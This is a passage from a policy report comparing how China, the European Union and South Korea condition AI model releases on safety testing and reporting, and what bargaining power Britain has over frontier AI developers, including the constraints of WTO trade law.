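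The same publicity would extend British influence abroad, but only if the evidence was good. A refusal based on a missing form would persuade nobody in other countries, but any company would find it difficult to ignore a refusal based on a demonstration that the model helps amateurs make nerve gas. The developer might then fix the model for all its customers.

A dispute over sexualised images of real people, which Grok had produced in large numbers, has partly tested Byrne's view. Narayan said in October that the government had stood up to "the richest man in the world", a reference to Musk, and had its position upheld in practice. Musk's companies did not abandon Britain over it. But ministers were relying on rules about harmful content, and they acted after the images had spread. xAI could also meet the demand by restricting one feature, and would lose far less by doing so than by holding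 back a model. The case makes Byrne's claim more believable for harms to people in Britain, but it is little evidence about a test for biological or hacking abilities.

### Ritchie on bargaining power

Ritchie, who helped write *From Turing to Tomorrow*, makes a more ambitious claim. He wants a regulator that enforces what companies have already promised. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to identify and manage serious risks, test models before deployment and tell governments how they had done so. Turning those promises into duties would limit the downside of setting a precedent, since a company would find it awkward to call its own commitments unreasonable.

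He argues on practical grounds for placing the duty on the developer. If models ought to resist tricks that defeat their safeguards, Britain can ask a handful of frontier companies once to ensure this, instead of asking thousands of schools, banks and clinics that lack the expertise and means to do it. Seat belt law similarly has rules for drivers but requires manufacturers to fit the belts.

Ritchie argues that a regulator need not automatically block any model, and that having one would give the government more choice and therefore more bargaining power over companies and other countries. The country's inequality supports this within limits. A government without legal powers can only accept a model or complain about it, whereas a regulator can ask for a change, set a date, restrict a single feature or refuse a single product. It can also take on one developer at a time, which matters because,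 on the figures above, Britain could bear losing one company's newest model but could not easily bear losing them all. An independent regulator is also harder for a company to intimidate than a minister facing an election.

The extra power is of little use against a company that expects Britain to give way, and a regulator that backed down in its first serious dispute would leave the country weaker than before. The power also would not have changed the two decisions of 2026 that Ritchie complains of most: Anthropic's choice of which organisations got early use of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the American government's decision to cut off Fable. In both cases Britain wanted more access to a model or more say over who received it, but the power to refuse models does not let a country obtain them. At most, it gives British negotiators something to offer in exchange,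 such as a faster test for a company that includes British hospitals among its early users.

He also disputes how much Britain would lose by going without a model. Supporters of maximum access say that if an American model helps someone to start a pandemic, Britain will need an equally capable model to find a cure. Ritchie thinks this holds only where defence is easier than attack. With a virus, attack is easier, because an attacker can fail many times and try again, while the defenders need a vaccine that works at once. Having the model therefore protects the country less than one might hope, and selling it widely at home may help British attackers too. This means Britain would lose less by refusing models with the most dangerous biological abilities. The argument is less persuasive for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair faults before an attacker arrives,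 provided they get it early enough.

Ritchie's last argument is political. He cites polls in which 89% of the British public wanted an independent AI regulator and 85% wanted stronger laws, as did 79% of the group most hopeful about AI. Support on that scale makes it easier for a government to pass a law. It is less clear that it would help ministers enforce one, because voters can favour a regulator in a poll and still be angry when the AI assistant they use at work stops improving.

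### What Britain has besides its customers

AISI's skill helps Britain negotiate with developers. Narayan puts its technical staff at over a hundred, and developers use their work for free. Cooperating with skilled testers earns a company more goodwill. Their skill also makes a compulsory test less burdensome, since they make fewer useless requests and are quicker to tell a real danger from a harmless oddity. Britain can hardly threaten to withdraw the service, because it would lose its own early warning, but it can offer more of it. A company that accepted British tests might get faster results, or a report that it could show to customers and other governments. Byrne's committee sees a business opportunity in this, and hopes that Britain will export AI assurance and so gain influence over the technology's development. AISI would first have to become less reticent, as it has so far declined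 to call any model safe.

In the week before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, also called for tests before release to become the norm. Burnham hopes to get other countries to agree to human control of AI through a proposed Manchester Compact. Neither Metreweli's call nor the proposed compact commits Britain to a law of its own, but British diplomats will find it hard to ask other governments for compulsory tests while British ministers describe them as counter-productive.

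Britain's other asset is Google DeepMind, the only leading developer with its headquarters in London, which means British law can apply directly to its offices, managers and researchers. Parliament could require it to report incidents, protect employees who raise concerns and let inspectors see how it uses unreleased models. These are the gaps on the committee's list that a condition of sale would do little to close. But DeepMind belongs to an American company that can train its models in data centres elsewhere and move senior researchers if the rules become a burden. If it left, Britain would lose jobs and expertise as well as a product, so its threat to leave is more serious than a foreign seller's. A rule for laboratories alone would also burden DeepMind but not OpenAI or Anthropic, whereas a condition of sale would apply to all three.

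## China and the European Union: what large markets obtain

Since 2023, China has required public AI services to satisfy government testers before launch. The European Union lets developers release a model without permission, but it can demand evidence about the model's risks, fine the developer and take the model off the market. Both markets are far larger than Britain's. China controls which AI services its residents can use, but American developers have stayed out, so its tests have little influence on American models. American developers still sell in the EU, which has obtained safety commitments from most of them, although some had already adopted similar practices.

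### How a Chinese service gets permission to launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API, according to AGORA's 2023 translation. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in practice almost any public chatbot, must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government.

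A filing sounds like paperwork, and under an earlier rule for recommendation algorithms it was. A company could file up to ten working days after launch. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, built a second and much harder procedure for generative AI, according to Bit Wise, in *sb 1047 with socialist characteristics*, a pseudonymous account based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still describe a "dual filing" requirement. A new chatbot typically goes through these steps:

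1. The company files its algorithm with the central CAC, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests the model against the national standard. It then submits a report on the results, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
3. It gives the provincial branch of the CAC accounts on the unreleased service, and officials or their contractors question the model.
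4. If the answers do not satisfy them, the company retrains the model and the officials test it again.
5. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company can launch it.

An app that only calls a model already on the list needs a simpler registration with the local CAC office.

Bit Wise reports that scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang described a system in which many firms merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The lawyers' accounts fit Sheehan's description better. They said a company cannot formally fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but that some companies may have to keep doing this for a long time. A company that cannot launch until officials are satisfied is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

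The wait has probably become shorter. In February 2026, Beijing officials promoting their own service said they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is twice as long as the 30-day test assumed earlier for Britain.

The list had 64 services in December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). By 31 October 2026 it had 1,245, including 133 added in September and October, and another 955 applications had completed the simpler registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The procedure clearly does not stop most of the industry. But the agency publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies changed their models to pass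 or gave up.

Many products also break the rules after launch or ignore them. In July 2026 the CAC said the first stage of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the number of services and applications on the two lists combined.

### What the Chinese tests measure

The current national standard, in force since November 2025, lists 31 types of risk in training data and answers, according to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Eight come under "socialist core values", nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard's reference method tests a model's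 answers in three main ways.

| Test | Minimum number of questions prepared | Minimum number sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model give safe answers? | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% safe in each check |
| Does it refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer questions it should answer? | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

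The requirement to answer stops a company from passing with a model that refuses anything sensitive. The questions it must answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to discuss politics in an acceptable way. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any other software filters it, so a developer cannot meet it just by putting a filter between the model and the user. The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

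It is hard to say exactly how much of this is political. Only three of the eight types of risk in the socialist-values group are plainly about protecting the state: subversion, damage to national security or the national image, and separatism. The others include terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. But the standard requires at least 50 questions on each type of risk in the socialist-values and discrimination groups, and only 20 on each of the rest. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 400, or 35%, are in the socialist-values group.

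Reports from 2024 suggest that politics made up a larger share of the tests in practice. Roughly half of the questions that companies had to train their models to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. Officials asked about political topics and President Xi Jinping, according to Euronews (2024), and one company failed its first round without learning why. The China Media Project describes filing as primarily a test of whether a model is likely to violate the Party's core values.

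None of the 31 types covers helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or a model escaping its operators' control. Some questions on these subjects could come under terrorism or national security, but the test checks a model's replies to prepared questions, not how much the model would help a skilled attacker over several days, which AISI tries to find out. A model can also pass with one unsafe answer in ten, a rate that may be tolerable for insults but would be far too high for instructions on spreading a virus. A Chinese pass therefore gives other governments little evidence about the dangers that concern Byrne's committee.

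*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new standards roadmap that shows growing concern among Chinese experts about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. The CAC already has a procedure for examining models before launch, so it could add tests for these dangers more easily than a government starting from nothing.

### Why American developers do not apply

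China blocks Western chatbots, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). The Interim Measures require the Cyberspace Administration of China to arrange technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, and they subject foreign investment in generative AI to China's investment laws. The main American developers also stay out by choice, not because they are waiting for a test result. OpenAI cut off API access from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate.

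An American developer that wanted to apply would have to train its model to answer some Chinese political questions acceptably and to refuse others, such as questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The national standard also requires a company to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and then to check samples of the filtered data. If officials inspect the service, the company has to explain where its data came from and how its algorithms work.

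In the developer's inequality, the precedent and the home government's displeasure would both count heavily against entering China. A company that censored its model for the Chinese government would find it harder to refuse similar demands elsewhere, and the US government treats AI as a race against China. No developer has published such a calculation, but the bans suggest that American companies do not think the Chinese market is worth entering.

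China can do without American models because its own companies offer substitutes. Losing one would do China little harm, so it can require tests even if they bring only a modest benefit. Britain could copy the Chinese procedure, but it would not have the same bargaining position because it has no comparable set of domestic developers.

Apple's case shows what China can obtain from an American company that badly wants to stay in its market. Greater China provided about 15% of Apple's sales in its 2025 financial year, mostly from devices. Apple began releasing Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, in the United States in October 2024. It got approval in China only in July 2026, reportedly with Baidu and Alibaba as partners (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). Alibaba's models were cleared for the service in October, but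 Apple had still not released it in mainland China (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*). By 9 November the regulatory filing also covered tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Apple accepted a delay of nearly two years and used Chinese models. This protected its phone business, but a company that sells only AI models has no such business to protect. Using Chinese models also made the Chinese version different from the one Apple sells elsewhere, so China's rule affected users in China but did not change the American version.

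China's experience weakens the common objection that compulsory tests before launch cripple an AI industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years and largely caught up with the United States in the same period. But Chinese developers had a huge home market without their strongest foreign competitors. They could also avoid some of the wait, since Bit Wise notes that companies may launch abroad first or concentrate on business customers while officials consider their filing. Semafor cites a Wall Street Journal report that some Chinese officials still hesitate to regulate too much, in case China falls into the second tier.

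### When a developer enters the EU market

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of its business. This applies whether or not customers pay, and regardless of where the company is based or trained the model. The company can supply the model through an API, an app or downloadable weights.

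This definition largely settles who is responsible when a model passes through other companies. If a German hospital buys Claude from Amazon, Anthropic still has the duties of the model's provider. A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, treats that company as the provider. The definition generally excludes models used only for internal research, so the Act, like any other condition of sale, has a gap for internal use.

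Duties under the EU's AI Act depend mainly on how much computation went into training a model. Models trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations need technical documentation and a copyright policy, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. From 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause harm on a large scale. The Commission's AI Office can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that about 18 models had passed the higher threshold by May 2026.

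The developer of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Since developers plan large training runs well in advance, the Commission can learn of a powerful model before it goes on sale.

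### The model report under the Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in broad terms, and the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models gives the details. Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting developers, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

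A company that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security first writes a general framework that sets the levels of risk it will accept. For each new model, it then prepares a Safety and Security Model Report, in which it describes the model and its expected uses, gives the evaluation results, explains the safeguards and argues that the remaining risks are acceptable. The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on sale. If the company is acting in good faith, it can send a shorter interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 working days later.

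The Act allows developers to do their own evaluations, but the Code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. Industry representatives complained that this requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chaired one of the Code's working groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

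According to CSIS, the Code also gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. This requirement would give the AI Office a formal right to information that AISI currently gets only if a company chooses to share it.

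Under these rules, a developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval and before the Office has read the report. The cost of delay in the developer's inequality is therefore close to zero. But Europeans may use a dangerous model for weeks before an official finds the problem in the report. If the model's weights are open, even a recall order would then come too late.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

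The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model through an API or to its source code. A scientific panel of outside experts can prompt such an evaluation by sending the Commission a formal alert.

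If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, restrict supply of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office may negotiate first, and the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the company breaks its duties, gives false information, denies access to a model or ignores an order. For Anthropic, 3% of the $67.8 billion in yearly revenue used earlier is about $2 billion, nearly as much as the high estimate of its yearly revenue from Britain.

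A mid-sized economy could put the same percentage into its own law, but the threat would be weaker. If half of revenue is profit, a year's profit from a market covers a fine of 3% of the company's total revenue only when that market provides at least 6% of the revenue. Britain provides between 1.4% and 3.2% of Anthropic's revenue. Germany and France alone provide 4% to 5% on the high estimate, so the EU probably passes 6%. A company that expected repeated maximum fines might leave Britain but would have more reason to stay in the EU and comply.

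At the start of December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months. A contested case would probably take longer than that, because the Commission would have to request information, perhaps evaluate the model, hear the developer's defence and reach a decision. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers' conduct so far is therefore evidence of how they respond to the prospect of enforcement, but we can infer little from it about what they would do if the Commission ordered one of them to withdraw its best model.

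### Who signed, and which products arrived late

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

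Meta could refuse to sign the Code and stay in Europe, where it has hundreds of millions of users, but it must still comply with the Act. Other developers can also reject the Code's methods and keep selling in Europe. This makes signing a less worrying precedent for companies, but it also means that the number of signatures overstates how much the EU has made them do.

European users have often waited longer than Americans for AI products. The best-known delays began before the Act's duties for models applied.

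| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Reason reported or given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, a chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information |
| Claude.ai | July 2023 | May 2024 | Anthropic gave no detailed reason |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Ireland's regulator objected to training on users' posts |
| Llama 3.2, Meta's image-reading models | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU-based companies | Meta cited unpredictable European regulation |
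| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple cited EU competition rules for large platforms |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI gave no detailed reason |

Where the companies or regulators gave a specific reason for a delay, it was data protection or competition law. Data protection law had also led Italy to block ChatGPT for several weeks in 2023. The delays show that developers are willing to keep a product out of even a very large market while they settle a legal question. Most of these products reached Europe within a year, which fits the earlier calculation that a company loses far less by waiting than by leaving for good.

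Duties on the model itself do not seem to have had the same effect. On 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States at the same time. It did not need official approval first. The most serious interruption of 2026 was the American government's decision in June to cut off foreign users of Fable. By then the EU's duties had been in force for ten months and had not led Anthropic to withdraw from Europe.

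This is some evidence against Jonathan Reynolds's fear that Britain would lose frontier models if it passed a law, but it applies only to a law like the EU's, which requires a report and does not delay release. A British test with a waiting period would require more of developers in return for access to a market several times smaller.

### The prediction of a Brussels effect

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published three months before ChatGPT, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung examined whether the EU's rules would spread. Building on Bradford's conditions, they tentatively concluded that both effects she describes, on companies' products and on other governments' laws, were likely for parts of the Act. They thought large American technology companies were especially likely to change their products worldwide if they sold "high-risk" systems, such as software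 that ranks job applicants.

They refined Bradford's point about indivisible products by arguing that the earlier in development a company has to separate its European product from its others, the more attractive it becomes to sell the European version everywhere.

The prediction about high-risk systems is still hard to test, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for them, which were due to apply from August 2026. The late releases in the table show that companies can easily treat markets differently at the point of sale, as their reasoning implied. Meta, for example, used a licence clause to exclude European companies from its image-reading models.

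Companies do much the same safety work on frontier models worldwide. This is consistent with a Brussels effect, but the influence may have run mainly from the companies to the Code. A comparison by Oxford researchers, cited by CSIS, found a great deal of agreement between the Code's safety chapter and policies that leading companies had already written. Some of those policies are older than the European rules. Anthropic published its first policy linking dangerous abilities to stronger safeguards in September 2023, three months before EU negotiators agreed on the Act.

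American states have also passed similar laws, including California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. This resembles the copying that Siegmann and Anderljung expected, but CSIS doubts that the EU was the main cause. It notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order popularised defining frontier models by computing power, and that many of the same companies, experts and campaign groups advised legislators on both sides of the Atlantic. Bengio, for example, supported an earlier Californian bill before he worked on the Code. CSIS calls this process coevolution, in which governments and companies borrowed from one another.

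CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than those of the American states, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. If developers extended the additional work these rules require to users outside Europe, that would be better evidence of a Brussels effect than safety policies they wrote before the Act existed.

### Whether the rules would survive American pressure

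The EU may be able to enforce rules only as long as they burden developers little, Leicht suggests in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He argues that whenever a requirement becomes too annoying, a frontier developer can call on the US government and use its own economic weight to get around the Code. He also thinks that such rules work best when few politicians are paying attention. The EU's data protection law gained acceptance partly because companies had built their procedures around it before strong opposition formed. Presidents now pay attention to AI, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules that affect American technology companies.

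A dispute under another European law gives this argument some support. In December 2025 the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Later that month the US government barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law. The Commission imposed the fine despite American objections, but €120 million is a small sum for Musk, and an order to withdraw a frontier model would probably provoke a much stronger response.

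Leicht accepts that the Code's safety chapter is a very effective way to implement the Act's rules on general-purpose models. But he objects that the benefit may be small compared with the effort, since California's S.B. 53 already requires some of the same transparency. He also points out that the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of the wider Act.

Defenders of the Code can reply that it affects companies even without a confrontation. Once a developer has hired staff to write model reports, arranged outside evaluations and set up a way to report incidents, continuing takes little extra effort. A legal duty also makes the work harder to abandon when a competitor is about to release a better model. This matters because companies do not reliably keep voluntary promises. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which found that only three of seven leading firms reported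 substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

The reply is convincing for the routine parts of the Code, which most large developers have accepted. It does not resolve Leicht's doubt about a recall or a very large fine, where the developer has much more to lose and the American government has more reason to intervene. The size of the European market helps the Commission in a dispute with a company, but it helps less in a dispute with another government, which can retaliate in trade or defence.

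A mid-sized economy would face the same pressure with fewer customers to offer. It could most easily ask for what developers already produce for the EU. Providing a copy of the model report on the day of release would take OpenAI or Anthropic almost no effort, so neither company would have much reason to leave or to ask the US government for help. The report would also give a body such as AISI evidence about a developer that had refused to let AISI test the model.

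## South Korea: a mid-sized economy's AI law under trade rules and tariff pressure

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes close to making market access conditional on safety tests. Companies that build the largest AI models, including those based abroad, must assess the risks and report to the government. But they can release a model without waiting for anyone to test it, and the largest fine is about $20,000. South Korea sold about $128 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, and the US government treats many foreign rules on American technology companies as trade barriers. A stricter law could therefore cost South Korean exporters far more than it would cost any AI developer.

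### Models covered by the safety duties

The safety duties in Article 32 apply only to an AI system that meets three conditions, according to 김 (2026) in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*. It must have been trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It must use the most advanced AI technology. There must also be reason to fear that it could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

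The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout development and operation. It must also set up a way to detect and respond to accidents, and submit the results of this work to the minister of science and ICT. Article 32 does not require the developer to submit the results before release, and it does not give officials access to the model, so the ministry relies on the developer's account of which risks it chose to look for and what it found.

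Korean developers are far from the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told President Lee Jae-myung that each company in the state programme for home-grown models gets 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to 서 (2026) in *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발*. If each chip performs 9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a company would need nearly five years to reach the threshold. With the 10,000 chips that Bae wanted, it would need about four months. Until a Korean company gets that much computing power, the duties can apply only to foreign developers.

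Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that in January 2026 the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the conditions. However, Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10²⁶, which would put both above the compute threshold. Officials may have distrusted the estimates, since developers rarely publish the real figures, or decided that the models failed one of the other two conditions. There is no public sign that the ministry has since checked a foreign model or found one that qualifies.

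### A fine worth minutes of profit

A foreign AI company with no office in South Korea may have to appoint a representative there. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, the requirement applies to companies that meet any one of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or a million daily users in South Korea. Before the rules were final, The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named those two companies as likely to need one. The representative is legally responsible for answering the ministry's questions and handling safety reports, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The requirement costs little and is useful because it gives officials a contact in South Korea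 who has to reply.

The maximum fine is 30 million won. According to Cooley, an American law firm, companies can be fined for failing to tell users about the use of AI, failing to appoint a representative, defying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. Careless safety work is not among these grounds, so the ministry would first have to order a developer to improve, and could fine it only for disobeying.

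On the earlier estimates, Anthropic's yearly revenue from South Korea is between $1.1 billion and $2.5 billion. If half of that is profit, South Korea's largest fine equals 9 to 20 minutes of that profit. The EU's maximum fine for Anthropic would be about 100,000 times as large. Even a company with just enough AI revenue to need a representative would lose 0.3% of that revenue, and it would probably pay the representative more than the fine for not having one.

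The ministry has a stronger power to order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. A suspension would put all the developer's Korean profit at risk, but the Act's penalty for ignoring the order is again 30 million won. A large developer would probably obey anyway, because it has Korean customers and business partners to keep and open defiance would alarm buyers in other countries. Still, officials can issue the order only after they have found a danger, and the Act gives them no regular way to look for one before launch.

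The ministry is hardly using these powers for now. It promised companies a grace period of at least a year, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the grace period covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. The exceptions are cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Jie notes that officials may extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions.

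### Why the Act has no test before release

The ministry that enforces the Act also promotes the AI industry, and it calls its approach "minimum regulation". Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, told reporters that the aim was not to stop AI development through regulation. He said the legislation had passed because the country needed a foundation for further discussion, not because it was perfect.

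The Act's closest provision to testing is Article 30, which offers "support for verification and certification" (Korea Legislation Research Institute's official translation). For "high-impact" uses such as hiring and loan decisions, the Act asks companies to try to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. A company that skips the assessment faces no order or fine, but public bodies must give priority to assessed products when they buy. This preference adds to goodwill in the developer's inequality while leaving the market open to products that have not been assessed.

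In September 2026, Bae gave an economic reason for caution, saying that a leading country that adjusts its speed is in a completely different position from one that slows itself down while trying to catch up (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*). The argument works against limits on Korean research, but much less well against a test for foreign models above 10²⁶ operations. Such a test would not restrict Korean developers and might even give them a little time to catch up, but Korean businesses that use American models would have to wait.

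The government's budget plans for 2027 also reflect its priorities, with less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) for AI safety and trust and more than 6 trillion won for performance and infrastructure, according to 박 (2026) in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. A compulsory test needs skilled public testers, and the government would have to pay them from the safety and trust budget.

South Korea's government also fears losing access to American models. After the United States restricted exports of Mythos in June, Lee told ministers to prepare on the assumption that access would be blocked. He compared the country's position to having someone else guard the front gate, who might take offence, throw it open and leave. Ha Jung-woo, the new head of AI policy in the president's advisory council, warned in August that controls on the best models could return at any time (Nam (2026),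 in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Both men want strong Korean models, which would strengthen the country's bargaining position as China's models strengthen China's. Until South Korea has them, its government is reluctant to give the United States another reason to cut off access.

In its comments on the draft decree, CCIA (2025), a Washington association of technology companies, complained that the law's term for an AI business was too broad. It asked the ministry to separate the duties of companies that build AI from those of companies that put it into services. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, called the computing threshold blunt and objected that the Act relies on paperwork about process instead of oversight of performance. Taken literally, the objection to paperwork is a reason to test models, because a test measures what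 a model can do, while a report mostly describes how the company worked.

The lawyer Kang Ji-won told a Seoul seminar in November 2026 that the word "provide" leaves another gap in the Act, because a bank that assesses loans with its own AI could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties to the applicants. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) also quotes Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, who thought the Act lacked enough detail on who pays when an AI agent causes an accident. But Jeong wanted the government to study the economic effects of any new rule before legislating.

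One pending bill could bring South Korea closer to compulsory testing. On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and other members proposed letting the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). It was one of nine amendment bills proposed in about six weeks, several of which would loosen the Act.

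### What trade law would require of a test

A compulsory test in South Korea or any other country would have to comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. For goods, these are in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. A government may not treat imports worse than similar domestic products, or restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. Legitimate aims include safety, health and national security, and the government can take into account the danger of doing nothing.

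The agreement has separate rules for the tests themselves. A test may be no stricter than needed to give adequate confidence that a product complies. Officials must finish it as quickly as possible, ask only for the information they need and keep that information confidential. They must also accept results from other countries whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure is as good as their own. A mid-sized economy that insisted on repeating an American or European test would therefore need to explain what its own test added.

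Equal treatment is a less obvious problem. In a country with no frontier developers, a rule on frontier models affects only foreign companies, even if it is written to apply to every company. This alone does not break WTO law, but the rule has to separate models by how dangerous they are. In 2012 the United States lost a WTO case because it had banned clove cigarettes, which came mainly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol ones, which were mostly American. The Appellate Body found that this discriminated against Indonesia, because both flavours attract young smokers. A computing threshold could be challenged on the same grounds if a Korean company built an equally dangerous model with less computation and escaped the test. A country can protect itself by testing any model that shows a certain ability, whoever made it.

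An AI system inside a car or a medical device is part of a good, while a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. WTO members have never settled which rules apply to software that a customer downloads. The General Agreement on Trade in Services is looser than the rules for goods in one respect, because a country has to give foreign suppliers equal treatment only in the sectors it has listed. But South Korea and Britain both listed computer services broadly.

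The services agreement has exceptions for measures necessary to protect life and health, public order or safety, as long as the country does not use them to discriminate arbitrarily or to hide protectionism. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons easily fits these exceptions. The national security exception covers only a few listed situations, including war and other emergencies in international relations.

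A dispute over online gambling shows how the exceptions work and how little a ruling can achieve. Antigua and Barbuda complained that the United States had shut out its betting websites. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that a country may ban a service to protect public morals, but faulted the United States because its law seemed to let American companies take online bets on horse races. When the United States did not open its market, WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua to withhold trade benefits worth $21 million a year, which was too little to change American policy. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, because the United States has blocked appointments, so a government that loses a case can leave it undecided by appealing.

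### Source code, weights and access through an API

Some trade agreements go further and forbid governments from demanding a program's source code, the instructions that programmers write. Under the best-known clause, Article 14.17 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a member may not require "the transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. A government can still order a company to change its code to comply with the law.

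Whether a safety test breaks this clause depends on what the testers ask to see. No tribunal has ruled on an AI model, so the table is based on the ordinary meaning of the clause's words.

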